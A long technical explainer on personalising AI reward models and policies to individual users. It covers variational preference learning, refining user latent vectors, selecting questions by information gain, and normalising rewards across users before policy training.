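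With half the labels flipped, VPL's accuracy falls to the level of the BTL baseline, and Poddar and colleagues conclude that VPL does as well as an ordinary reward model when it has no information about the user. That would follow if the encoder had become uncertain, but accuracy alone can't show that it had. On a dataset like UF-P-2, where the two types disagree about every pair, BTL scores 50%, and so does a model that confidently picks a type at random. In the chatbot example, the same random guess would score 50%, compared with 58% for the pooled model. Repeating the test on data where users mostly agree would show whether bad labels make VPL worse than BTL.

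### Refining the estimate by gradient steps

The encoder uses the same weights for every user, so its output for each user is an approximation. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026), which studies models where each individual has hidden parameters, divides the error into three parts. The variational family gap arises when the chosen type of distribution can't match the shape of the posterior, as when a normal distribution is used to approximate a posterior with two peaks. The amortisation gap comes from using one encoder for everyone, and the optimisation gap comes from training that didn't reach the best encoder.

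A developer can reduce the last two by continuing the search for each user. The networks stay fixed, z starts at the encoder's estimate, and gradient steps adjust it to minimise

−Σᵢ log σ(r(Aᵢ, z) − r(Bᵢ, z)) + ½‖z‖²,

where Aᵢ is the response the user chose in pair i and the last term is the standard normal prior. In VPL the language model's embedding of a response doesn't depend on z, so the system can compute it once and run the gradient steps through the small reward network alone. The result is a single point, so it doesn't fix the shape of the posterior or give a new measure of uncertainty. It can't repair a poor reward model either.

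The potential gain from refinement depends on the size of the amortisation gap. *The Diffusion Encoder* (2026) cites earlier work in which this gap was often the largest part of the error. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) studies regression with encoders that average over the n items in a context set. It derives that one component of the gap, the error in the variance, shrinks in proportion to 1/n, or 1/n² if the encoder also averages products of features. If VPL behaves similarly with preference labels, its encoder is least accurate when labels are scarce, which is also when refinement has the least data.

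Overfitting is the main risk. Eight labels can't determine 1,024 numbers, and without a penalty the gradient steps could push all eight predictions close to 100% even if the user had answered at random.

Xu and colleagues take 100 steps and use a different penalty, (λ/2)‖z − z₀‖², where z₀ is the encoder's estimate. This keeps the refined z near a sensible starting point, but the encoder has already used the same labels to produce z₀, so the labels count twice. In the worked example, if the encoder gives exactly the right answer and λ is 1, refinement moves the prediction after one label from 60% to 67%, and the prediction after four labels from 74% to 84%. A penalty centred on the prior would leave both predictions unchanged. *Personality Latents* (2026), which infers a vector from a person's writing, penalises ‖z‖² and takes a few dozen steps.

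Xu and colleagues also alternate between refining each user's z and retraining the reward model on the refined values, which may help the model correct for the overconfidence. They don't report results for the same system without refinement, so the effect of refinement is unknown.

*Personality Latents* proposes using the gap between the encoder's estimate and the refined one to measure what is lost by inferring z in one pass. To check whether refinement helps, a developer can refine z for users in the training data, test the result on pairs left out of their context sets, and use that test to choose the penalty and the number of steps. A better fit to the user's own labels isn't enough evidence, because the gradient steps are designed to produce it.

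Rescaling z is a simpler correction. When Xu and colleagues moved their encoder to a different survey and population, they replaced z with z̄ + s(z − z̄), where z̄ is the average user's z, and chose s on a separate group of people. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) gives a reason to tune s, because moving the user's vector away from the origin quickly produced personalised behaviour there, but moving it too far overshot. A single scale fitted to many people is also much less likely to overfit than a separate vector fitted to each person.

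### A direct test in robotics

In *Latent Embedding Adaptation for Human Preference Alignment in Diffusion Planners*, Ng, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of fitting only a user's vector. They trained a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, to produce movements for three simulated robots. They then froze the model and used a user's labels to fit two 16-number vectors, one to help it reconstruct the movements the user chose and the other to help it reconstruct the movements the user rejected. To generate a new movement, the model follows the first vector and steers slightly away from the second.

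In the main experiment, a simulated user labelled the pairs, always preferring the movement with the higher task score. Fine-tuning the model's weights on 10 or 25 labelled pairs often made the model worse. Fitting the vectors improved it even with 10 pairs, and 50 pairs were generally enough, though one of the six tasks needed 100.

Fitting the vectors was also less sensitive to the number of updates. All the methods did best at around 5,000. Fine-tuning then got steadily worse, with a rapid decline after 30,000, while the fitted vectors got a little worse at 15,000 and then stayed level. This matters because a developer with ten labels from a user has no good way to tell when to stop.

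Three real people also labelled 100 pairs each, following a rule of their own, such as keeping the body upright. They then voted for the generated movements that best matched their rule, and most of their votes went to movements generated from the fitted vectors. Ng and colleagues had asked them to apply their rule consistently, so this test was easier than one with typical users would be.

These results support adapting a few numbers instead of a whole model. They are weaker evidence for refining z in VPL, because Ng and colleagues have no encoder and start from random values. They also use a reconstruction loss, which has its minimum at a finite vector, while a BTL loss on labels that all agree keeps falling as z grows. VPL would probably need a penalty to be as stable.

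### Borrowing from similar users

A system with only two or three labels from someone can also use information about similar people. VPL does this indirectly, because both networks were trained on other users' data. A prior that matches the population helps further. In the chatbot example, which has two known types of user, the predicted chance that a user repeats a choice of the short answer is 75% after one such choice. In the worked example, which uses a generic normal prior, the corresponding chance after one label is 60%.

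In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) borrow from similar users more explicitly. Their reward model is a language model that reads a user's past choices, writes a description of the user and a weighted list of criteria, and scores responses against the list. The model has no z. To find similar users, they embed these written descriptions and group them into 50 clusters. Each cluster has a prototype, a vector that starts at the cluster's centre. Further training adjusts the prototype to help predict the choices of users in the cluster, with penalties that keep it near the centre and prevent abrupt changes.

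For a new user, the system finds the nearest prototype and selects the most similar people in its cluster. It scores each response several times using the new user's history and once using each similar person's history. The final score is the average of the scores from the new user's history plus the average of those from similar people's histories, so similar people's histories get half the weight no matter how many labels the new user has given. Bayes' rule would reduce that weight as the new user gives more labels.

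The table shows the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model that sees three past choices per user, tested on the two sets of real users' choices that Ryan and colleagues filtered.

| Scores averaged | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 own | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 8 own | 73.6% | 65.8% |
| 8 own, 4 borrowed | 74.3% | 67.5% |
| 16 own | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 16 own, 8 borrowed | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 32 own | 75.6% | 67.7% |
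| 16 own, 16 borrowed | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 8 borrowed only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Adding four borrowed scores to eight of the user's own raised accuracy by 0.7 points on Chatbot Arena and 1.7 on PRISM. The standard errors are roughly 1.5 to 1.9 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.6 to 0.9 on PRISM, so only the PRISM gain is likely to be more than chance. Part of that gain comes from averaging more scores, since sixteen of the user's own did nearly as well. Borrowing from sixteen people instead of eight lowered accuracy by more than three points on both datasets, presumably because the extra people were less similar to the user.

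VPL scored 58.1% and 58.3% in the same comparison, below an ordinary BTL reward model at 67.2% and 63.3%. P-GenRM was already well ahead of VPL when it used only the user's own choices, so borrowing from other users accounts for very little of its lead.

Borrowing should matter most with one or two labels, but Zhang and colleagues don't report results with borrowing for those cases. Without borrowing, accuracy on Chatbot Arena was 59.8% with one label, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. The jump from two labels to three is surprisingly sharp, though its exact size is uncertain because the standard errors are about 2 points. A system with only one label would also have trouble finding the right prototype, since it has to infer the user's description from that label.

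Their test of sparse histories on another dataset, LaMP-QA, doesn't settle the question. Each reward model saw three past interactions per user and ranked six language models by the quality of their answers. P-GenRM with borrowing had an average rank correlation of 0.638 with the reference ranking, compared with 0.619 for a general model about thirty times larger. With six items, this correlation can change only in steps of 0.057, and the two models differed by one step in each of the three subject areas. The test also didn't include P-GenRM without borrowing.

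### Preferences that change

VPL treats all of a user's labels as evidence about one fixed z, and its context set doesn't record when the user gave each label. Suppose the user in the worked example chooses A sixteen times and then starts to prefer B. The model counts all labels equally, so it keeps predicting A until the seventeenth choice of B.

Giving old labels less weight speeds this up. If every new label reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, the model switches to B after six choices. But the model also becomes less confident about users whose tastes don't change. The total weight of their labels never exceeds that of ten new labels, so the prediction can't rise above 84%, however many times they choose A. A developer could get a similar effect in VPL by dropping the oldest labels from the context set. Adding each label's age to the encoder's input would be more flexible, but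 the encoder could learn to use it only from training data in which people's tastes change.

The system could also watch for choices that the model gave a low probability. For example, after sixteen choices of A, the model gives three choices of B in a row a probability of about 0.4%. If the user makes those choices, the system could discard the old labels or ask the user a few questions again.

Re-encoding helps when a user's tastes change often. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that adapting a model's parameters to each user by backpropagation takes a lot of computation to repeat and can overfit limited feedback. Their method updates a small set of weights without backpropagation. Refining only z takes less computation but still has to be restarted whenever new labels arrive.

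Some apparent changes in a user's preferences depend on the situation rather than on time. Zhang and colleagues describe someone who wants short answers while driving and expressive ones in casual conversation. For one PRISM user, their model gave creativity a weight of 10 out of 100 on a question about music. On a question about moral responsibility, it dropped creativity from the list and gave philosophical engagement a weight of 15. VPL can represent such a person with a single z because its reward model also takes the prompt as input, but only if the training data included users with similar patterns. If a user's labels are all about music, VPL may infer little about what they want from a discussion of ethics.

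### Encoders with a fixed number of inputs

For the control tasks, Poddar and colleagues used a plain feed-forward encoder and tried context sets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 pairs. Such an encoder takes a fixed number of labelled pairs, but real users will often have labelled fewer or more.

If there are too few labels, the developer can fill the empty places with a blank marker, as long as training included it. Repeating the user's labels is a mistake because the encoder would treat the copies as new evidence. In the worked example, entering one label four times would raise the prediction from 60% to 74%.

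If there are too many, the developer can encode them in groups and combine the results. With a standard normal prior and normal posteriors, two groups with means μ₁ and μ₂ and precisions p₁ and p₂ (a precision is 1 divided by the variance) give

precision = p₁ + p₂ − 1, mean = (p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂) / (p₁ + p₂ − 1).

The −1 is there because each group's posterior already includes the prior, which should count only once. For two groups of eight labels that all favour A, each posterior peaks at 1.48 and the formula gives 1.92, close to the 1.97 from encoding all sixteen together. Averaging the two means would leave the estimate at 1.48 and the prediction at 81% instead of 87%. The same formula can update an old posterior with new labels, so the old labels don't need to be stored. But the formula depends on the encoder's standard deviations being accurate, and there is no reason to expect that with a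 KL weight of 0.

The attention layer in the language-model version of VPL accepts any number of pairs, but the model may still do badly with numbers it wasn't trained on. Training on UF-P-2 always used eight pairs, so an encoder trained on it has never been given two pairs or thirty. Training should cover the whole range the developer expects from real users, starting with a single label.

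## Choosing which questions to ask a new user

VPL can infer a user's tastes from a few labels, but some questions reveal far more than others. A developer can compare questions before asking them by estimating their expected information gain, which is how much an answer will reduce uncertainty about the user on average. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces the measure to Lindley's 1956 work.

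### Information gain with two types of user

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. For an event with probability p,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If y is the user's answer to a question, the expected information gain about z is

H(z) − E_y[ H(z | y) ],

which is the uncertainty about the user before the answer minus the average uncertainty after it. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, work mostly with an equivalent formula:

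H(y) − E_z[ H(y | z) ].

This is the uncertainty about the answer when we don't know the user, minus the average uncertainty that would remain if we did. It is often easier to compute, because a pairwise choice has only two possible answers while z may have hundreds of dimensions.

Suppose half of a chatbot's users like detail and half like brevity. The table compares three questions we could ask a new user, each offering a choice between responses A and B.

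| | Detail type picks A | Brevity type picks A | H(y) | Average H(y given type) | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types disagree | 88.1% | 11.9% | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 bits |
| Brevity type is indifferent | 88.1% | 50% | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.13 bits |
| Types agree | 88.1% | 88.1% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 bits |

When the types agree, we still can't fully predict the answer, but only because of noise. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with a game of guessing a famous person. The answer to whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has an entropy of 0.89 bits. But the entropy would still be 0.88 bits if we knew who the person was, so the question gives only 0.01 bits of information about who they are. Asking whether the person is European gives 0.80 bits.

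The value of a question also depends on earlier answers. Suppose we keep asking questions on which the two types disagree.

| Answers so far | Probability of the likelier type | Value of another such question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.47 bits |
| One | 0.88 | 0.21 bits |
| Two that point to the same type | 0.98 | 0.04 bits |
| Two that contradict each other | 0.50 | 0.47 bits |

### VPL's fixed set of questions

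Poddar and colleagues choose a whole set of questions at once, using a trained VPL model:

1. Draw many random sets of Q questions from the preference dataset, with Q between 2 and 8.
2. List all 2^Q ways a user could answer each set, and run each one through the encoder to get a distribution over z.
3. Score each set by the mutual information between the answers and z, which is another name for expected information gain.
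4. Keep the set with the highest score and give it to every new user.

With S candidate sets, the search takes on the order of S × Q passes through the model, each covering between 4 and 256 answer patterns. The search runs only once, so the only computation for each new user is encoding their labels.

The calculation treats all answer patterns as equally likely, which can rank the wrong question first. In the earlier example, one type answers A 95% of the time and the other 60% of the time. If the types are equally common, users choose B only 22.5% of the time, and the question gives 0.14 bits of information about the user's type. Weighting both answers equally inflates this to 0.27 bits. A question that one type answers with A 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time gives 0.19 bits under either weighting, so the assumption would make us reject the better question. The developer could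 get more realistic probabilities by averaging the reward model's predictions over draws of z from the prior.

The score also depends on the encoder's standard deviations. Poddar and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks, where they kept the KL penalty. They suggest that the method could also work for language models, but they trained their UltraFeedback encoders without that penalty, so those encoders may give unreliable standard deviations.

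According to the paper's appendix, about two chosen questions worked as well as about eight random ones in the control tasks. The main text gives a smaller reduction, to half as many questions. Either result is plausible if many questions are uninformative. For example, if users disagreed on only a quarter of the questions, a random set of eight would contain two useful ones on average.

A system that asks every new user a fixed set of questions can't use early answers to choose later ones. Suppose there are eight types of user. One question splits them into two groups of four, each group needs its own question to split it into pairs, and each pair needs its own question to separate its members. An adaptive system needs only three questions to identify a user who answers consistently, but a fixed set must include all seven.

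### VISTA: asking about what the system needs to predict

VISTA, which Xu and colleagues published in October 2026, chooses survey questions one at a time. Its encoder is based on VPL's. Before each question, VISTA draws 64 samples of z from the current posterior. For each survey question, a logistic regression fitted to other respondents predicts how a person with each sampled z would answer.

VISTA then picks the question with the highest expected predictive information gain. This is the mutual information between the answer to that question and the answers to the target questions, which the developer wants to predict. VPL's criterion instead counts any information about z, even if it doesn't help predict those answers.

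Suppose z records two unrelated tastes, one for length and one for humour, and each divides users evenly. Users answer a question about humour according to their taste 97% of the time and a question about length 88.1% of the time. The humour question gives 0.81 bits about z and the length question gives 0.47, so VPL's criterion would pick the humour question. But if the chatbot only needs to choose between detailed and short answers, the target is the user's next choice on length. The humour question gives no information about that target and the length question gives 0.26 bits, so VISTA's criterion would pick the length question. The choice of criterion matters less when the targets cover everything that z represents.

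VISTA stops when the best remaining question scores below a set fraction of the score of the user's first question. Xu and colleagues chose the fraction using a separate group of people. In the two-type example, with a fraction of one quarter, questioning would stop after two consistent answers, because the next question would be worth 0.04 bits, compared with 0.47 for the first. A user who gave contradictory answers would get more questions. People who answer at random could get many more, so the system also needs a limit on the number of questions.

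The main test used World Values Survey answers from 5,652 people in the US and UK. Xu and colleagues held out 848 of these people for testing. They rewrote each item as a choice between first-person statements, such as that religion is or is not important in the person's life. They also used PrimeX, a survey of 858 Americans' opinions and beliefs about the world, and Food2D, a set of simulated food preferences. The table compares VISTA with standard adaptive testing, which places each person on a single scale and stops once that placement is precise enough. Each percentage is the share of the accuracy gain from a full set of answers that was retained when questioning stopped.

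| Dataset | VISTA: questions | VISTA: gain kept | Adaptive testing: questions | Adaptive testing: gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 8.1 of 131 | 93.5% | 6.7 | 31.2% |
| PrimeX | 8.4 of 33 | 62.5% | 9.6 to 10 | 58.3% |
| Food2D | 14.7 of 20 | 95.6% | 10.0 of 20 | 93.4% |

(For Food2D, the shares are of each method's own gain from twenty comparisons. VISTA's gain was larger.)

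On the World Values Survey, continuing to ten questions raised VISTA's accuracy by 0.32 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. The best stopping threshold for adaptive testing kept 42.2% of the gain. The difference on PrimeX is not statistically significant.

Xu and colleagues attribute VISTA's lead to the questions it asks, because the systems were equally accurate before the first question. But the systems also turn answers into predictions differently. Even with well-chosen questions, a single scale poorly summarizes views on religion, economics, science and a dozen other topics. Giving the same VISTA model random questions is a fairer test of the selection rule.

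The full gain is also small. VISTA, which uses z to steer a language model, beat the best version of adaptive testing by 1.65 points. That lead was about half of the full gain, so the whole questionnaire added only about 3 points. In a separate test with all of a person's recorded answers, the steered model predicted 64.9% of the remaining answers, compared with 63.3% when it used an average z. The value model that supplies z did better without the language model, at 78.9% compared with 72.7%. This result is more relevant to VPL, which also scores options directly.

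### Questions about preferences themselves

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li et al., 2026) asks users directly about criteria such as humour or formal definitions. Its system, CAPE, first learns from complete preference profiles how preferences on different criteria correlate. If people who dislike a conversational tone often want formal definitions, an answer about tone also changes the prediction about definitions. The tested version uses Bayesian linear regression with about 12,000 parameters. For a new user, CAPE chooses either the question with the highest information gain about z or the one whose answer is most uncertain, depending on the dataset.

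CAPE was tested on medical, mathematical, social and commonsense problems. Simulated users cared about two to four criteria on average, and the system could ask about five of fifteen. A language model then wrote a response using the predicted profile. In the scores below, 0 is the score of a response written with no preference information, and 100 is the score of one written with the user's complete profile.

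| Method | Medical | Mathematics | Social | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population average, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 5 questions | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| CAPE, 5 questions | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

CAPE averaged 80.8, compared with 68.5 for an 8-billion-parameter language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. Using the population's average preferences without asking anything scored 75.5, so CAPE's five questions added about 5 points. Bose and colleagues also report that, on the social and commonsense problems, the reinforcement-learning model scored lower after fifteen questions than CAPE did after one. Much of that difference comes from knowing the population, since the average profile also beat the reinforcement-learning model in both domains.

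Choosing questions adaptively helped little. After five questions, it had closed 24% of the gap between the population average and a perfect profile, compared with 21% for random questions, which saved about one question per user. When Bose and colleagues removed the learned correlations between criteria, performance stayed close to the population average no matter how many questions the system asked. A developer with a limited budget should therefore probably learn how preferences correlate before working on question selection.

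This saving is much smaller than in Poddar and colleagues' control tasks, possibly because correlations let CAPE learn something from almost any answer, whereas a robot learns nothing by asking about an object that everyone puts in the same place. Training CAPE also requires complete profiles, which are harder to collect than the pairwise labels VPL uses.

### Learning while answering

*T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) avoids a separate survey by collecting choices on the user's own requests. It treats each request as a round of a duelling bandit, a learning problem in which the system offers two options and observes which one is chosen. The system must balance exploitation (offering what it predicts the user will prefer) against exploration (offering something it can learn from).

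T-POP writes both responses one token at a time with a frozen language model, and a small reward network influences which token comes next. One response follows the network's current best guess. The other also gets a bonus for exploring,

√( (g₂ − g₁)ᵀ V⁻¹ (g₂ − g₁) ),

where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two responses' rewards with respect to the network's weights. The matrix V accumulates the gradient differences from earlier pairs. The bonus is therefore large when the responses differ in a way that earlier choices haven't tested. After each choice, the system retrains the reward network on the user's whole history.

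In tests with GPT-4o as the simulated user, reward scores rose sharply over the first 20 choices and peaked after 40 to 60. T-POP needs more labels than VPL because it learns each user's reward network without data from other people. The exploration bonus raised the reward score by 0.13, compared with 0.06 for a simpler method that adds randomness to the choice of tokens.

T-POP's reward scores were 14.7% higher on average than those of AMULET, an earlier method for steering a frozen model, though the two were nearly tied on Llama-3.1-8B. T-POP's responses beat the base model's in 94.2% of comparisons, but that is only about five percentage points more than the roughly 89% achieved by stating the preference in the prompt. The simulated users also had simple preferences, wanting responses that were creative, verbose, concise or uplifting.

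In the noise test, flipping 30% of the choices lowered the reward score only from 0.656 to 0.649. With 50% flipped, the score was still 0.610, compared with 0.451 for an untrained reward network. Flipping half the choices removes all information about the user's preferences, so more than three-quarters of the improvement over the untrained network seems to have come from something else.

### Can language models find out by asking?

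A chatbot could also ask questions in ordinary conversation, without an explicit distribution over z. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 frontier models with simulated users whose preferences were hidden. The models could ask up to five questions but asked 1.42 on average. In 29.0% of cases, the response they tried to personalise fit the user's preferences worse than a generic one. Personalising also reduced accuracy on mathematical problems by 3.5%.

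*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark in which a model questions a simulated user and attempts the task after every answer. The model succeeds if its output satisfies all the user's hidden preferences. When the user had three hidden preferences, the four models tested succeeded about 90% of the time on medical questions but only 20% to 50% of the time on shopping questions.

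In one example, a user who avoided spicy food asked for restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then the type of restaurant, then dietary restrictions, and the user's third answer revealed the preference. Qwen2.5-7B first asked about regions of India, local dishes and festivals, and the preference emerged only in the fifth answer. Questions that are too narrow have low information gain because they distinguish between possibilities that most users don't care about.

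A model may find out a user's preference and still fail to use it. The most common errors were forgetting or contradicting a stated preference and applying it only partly. Success was much higher when users could comment on drafts. On patent summaries, GPT-4o-mini improved from 64% to 100%. These models were small even for 2025, and the frontier models in *PrefDisco* are also out of date, so current success rates may be considerably higher.

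Choudhury and colleagues got better questions from language models by calculating information gain explicitly. Their method has the model list possible answers to the puzzle, discards those that conflict with what the user has said, and scores candidate questions against the rest. In 20 Questions, this raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with letting the model choose its own questions. It also improved film recommendations, including when a different model simulated the user.

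### When the model of the user is wrong

Information gain is calculated from the system's posterior, so a wrong posterior leads to poor questions. Suppose the encoder assigns 99.9% probability to one user type after a single answer, when Bayes' rule justifies only 88%. The estimated gain from another question would be 0.002 bits instead of 0.21. The system would stop asking, and 12% of users would be left with the wrong type. If the encoder has collapsed, every question has an estimated gain of zero, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

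Language models make similar mistakes. Choudhury and colleagues found that GPT-4o often proposed possibilities that conflicted with earlier answers and became confident too soon, so their method filters the possibilities and weights the rest equally. Searching a large pool of questions can also magnify errors, because the highest-scoring question is often one whose value the model overestimates.

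A user unlike anyone in the training data is harder to detect, because the selected questions distinguish between known types and the encoder will place the user near one of them. To check for this, a developer can add a few random questions and leave the answers out of the context set. If the model predicts those answers badly, its estimate of the user is probably wrong.

### Unreliable answers

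If users in the two-type example followed their type only 70% of the time, a question on which the types disagree would provide 0.12 bits of information instead of 0.47. Two matching answers would justify 84% confidence in the user's type. A system that still assumed 88.1% consistency would calculate 98% and stop asking questions too early.

*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad et al., 2026) points out that people give unreliable answers when two items are nearly identical or have almost nothing in common. BTL handles nearly identical items correctly because their rewards are close, so it predicts that each will be chosen with a probability near 50%. But it can predict a confident choice between two very different items that a person finds hard to compare. The paper's response model allows for both cases, and its method constructs informative pairs directly, which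 takes less computation than scoring every pair in a large pool.

Choosing questions well can also make a system more vulnerable to users' mistakes, because the system collects fewer answers. Two well-chosen questions may work as well as eight random ones when users answer consistently, but a single mistaken answer then affects half of the evidence.

### The cost of asking

Information gain doesn't account for the user's time, and Xu and colleagues note that people answer long surveys less carefully as they go on. Gaining information also may not improve the response. In the two-type example, one answer lets the chatbot pick the right style for 88% of users. A second answer adds 0.21 bits of information but leaves that figure at 88%, because the chatbot keeps the same style if the two answers agree and has to guess if they disagree. A third answer can break the tie, which raises the figure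 to 96%.

It would be better to estimate how much each further question is likely to improve the responses and to stop when the improvement no longer justifies the user's effort. In *PrefDisco*, the benefit levelled off after about three to five questions. Someone who wants a single answer may not tolerate even that many, while someone who will use the chatbot every day might accept a longer survey. T-POP's pairs take more reading than a survey question, but they answer something the user wanted to know.

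## Training a policy on the personalised reward

A chatbot or robot can adapt its behaviour to the user only if its policy, like the reward model, takes z as an input. The policy then chooses an action a in a situation s with probability π(a | s, z), so one network can serve every user and behave differently for each.

Poddar and colleagues trained policies of this kind for simulated robots, using recorded movements with no rewards attached:

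1. Take a recorded movement and draw a z from the prior.
2. Give every state in the movement the reward r(s, z), and store z with it.
3. After labelling the whole dataset this way, train the policy by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded behaviour without further trial and error.
4. When a new user arrives, infer z from a few labelled pairs and feed it to the finished policy.

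Training the policy requires no further labels. A recording of a robot driving to the red corner of a maze gets a high reward under one z and a low one under another, and the policy learns which behaviour is rewarded under each z.

The KL penalty, which Poddar and colleagues kept for these tasks, helps real users' values of z resemble draws from the prior. Kim and Kim describe a version that draws z from the posteriors of actual users, which avoids any mismatch for users like those in the training data.

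### Putting rewards on a common scale

One policy has to learn from the rewards of many users at once, but preference labels don't make those rewards comparable. Poddar and colleagues point out that rewards of 100 and 50 explain a choice just as well as rewards of 50 and 0. BTL uses only the difference between the two rewards, so the rewards for each z can be shifted by a different arbitrary constant.

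Labels also only weakly constrain the size of the reward gap when a user is consistent. If someone always picks A over B, a gap of 20 fits slightly better than a gap of 10, and the learned gap depends on when training stops. The simulated users in the maze experiment are consistent because they always prefer the state closer to their goal.

Both problems can distort training. The policy's value estimates add up future rewards, so with the discount factor of 0.99 that Poddar and colleagues used, adding a constant of 50 to every reward raises each estimate by as much as 5,000. The network must then learn small differences between actions from very large numbers. Their algorithm, implicit Q-learning, also imitates recorded actions, weighting each by e^(10 × advantage), where the advantage is how much better an action is than usual. An advantage of 0.1 gives a weight of 2.7, while an advantage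 of 1 gives about 22,000, though implementations usually cap it. A user whose learned rewards are on a larger scale therefore gets a much more selective policy, even if their tastes are no stronger.

The remedy is to replace the raw reward with the average probability that this user would prefer the state to others:

r′(s, z) = average over s′ in C of σ(r(s, z) − r(s′, z)).

C is a comparison set of 1,000 states from the recordings. Here is a small example with two users, three states and those same three states as the comparison set:

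| State | Ana, raw | Ana, rescaled | Ben, raw | Ben, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 0.30 | 50 | 0.17 |
| Middle | 1 | 0.50 | 60 | 0.50 |
| Best | 2 | 0.70 | 70 | 0.83 |

Ben's constant disappears. The range of Ben's rewards was ten times Ana's and is now 1.6 times.

The rescaled reward is a Borda count for a single user, so it keeps that user's ranking of states. But reinforcement learning adds up rewards along a path, so rescaling can change the ranking of paths. Suppose the comparison set contains states with raw rewards of 0, 0, 5 and 20. A path through a 0 and a 20 has a higher raw total than a path through two 5s (20 against 10), but a lower rescaled total (1.13 against 1.24). This may matter little in practice, since consistent labels provide little information about the size of the raw gaps.

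Poddar and colleagues call this version VPL + SPO, after Self-Play Preference Optimization, an earlier algorithm that uses a similar calculation. In the maze it had a higher success rate than two other ways of normalising. Batch normalisation, which divides each reward by the average reward for that z, failed badly. Poddar and colleagues attribute this to heavily biased rewards. The arbitrary constant in the rewards could cause such a failure by making the average negative. For example, rewards of −3, 0 and 2 have an average of −1/3, and dividing by it gives 9, 0 and −6, which reverses the user's preferences.

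Maximum normalisation divides every reward by the largest one found for any z. Using a single divisor keeps the numbers small but leaves Ben's range ten times as large as Ana's. The method did reasonably well in the maze and about as well as VPL + SPO at placing objects, where the recordings contained no poor movements.

### Results on simulated robots

The baselines were BTL, two versions of distributional preference learning, and an oracle with access to every user's true reward. Poddar and colleagues ran five random seeds and plotted the success rates but did not give the numbers, so the table describes the outcomes in words.

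| Task | What users disagree about | How the robot acts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, two goals | Which goal to reach | Trained policy | VPL came close to the oracle; the baselines converged on a wrong goal |
| Maze, ten goals | Which goal to reach | Trained policy | VPL succeeded more often; the baseline settled on one goal |
| Object placement | Which of two spots on a table | Trained policy | VPL used the right spot; the baselines picked one at random |
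| Bowl placement, 5 users | Which of five places in a home | Picks the highest reward | VPL was mostly right; BTL followed the majority and chose the desk |
| Bowl placement, 100 users | Which of five places in a home | Picks the highest reward | VPL was well ahead of the baselines |
| Tidying | Sorting by function or by material | Picks the highest reward | VPL adapted if it could ask enough questions; the baselines sorted one way for everyone |

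Only the maze and object-placement tasks test a policy trained on z. In the other two environments, built-in routines handle the driving and gripping, and the robot chooses the place with the highest inferred reward. It compares rewards under a single z, so the scale problem doesn't arise.

The test with 100 users is also easier than it sounds. Each user ranks all five places, but the robot only has to find the favourite, so there are five possible answers. If favourites were evenly spread, a robot that ignored the user would be right about 20% of the time.

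As in the language experiments, none of the learned baselines could use a new user's labels. The results show that z can steer a policy when users fall into clear types, but they don't show that VPL steers it better than a simpler method would. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* later used VPL as a baseline on other simulated robots.

### From robots to language models

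In their 2024 language experiments, Poddar and colleagues trained a reward model but didn't train a chatbot to maximise it, so their accuracy figures don't show that users would have received better answers.

Kim and Kim write down an objective for the missing step but don't test it. For a prompt x and a response y, the policy should maximise the average of

r(x, y, z) − λ · KL( π(y | x, z) ‖ π₀(y | x) ),

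where π₀ is the language model before reinforcement learning and λ sets the penalty for moving away from it. For each z, the best policy is proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y, z)/λ). Adding a constant to a user's rewards has no effect here, but their scale matters a great deal. Suppose π₀ gives short and detailed answers equally often and λ is 1. A user with a reward gap of 0.2 in favour of short answers gets them 55% of the time, one with a gap of 2 gets them 88% of the time, and one with a gap of 20 practically always gets them.

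Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training language models, can correct for differences in reward scale between users. It samples a group of responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If each group is scored for a single user, Ana's rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and Ben's of 50, 60 and 70 both become −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

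Pooling the two users' responses brings the problem back. Even Ana's favourite response scores −0.95, which trains the policy to produce it less often. It is only 0.07 ahead of her least favourite, while Ben's scores span 0.67. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) derives these two errors in general form, one from using the wrong average and one from using the wrong scale. Normalising each user separately also has a drawback. Rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 also become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so when a user has almost no preference between responses, small errors in the reward model can determine what the policy learns.

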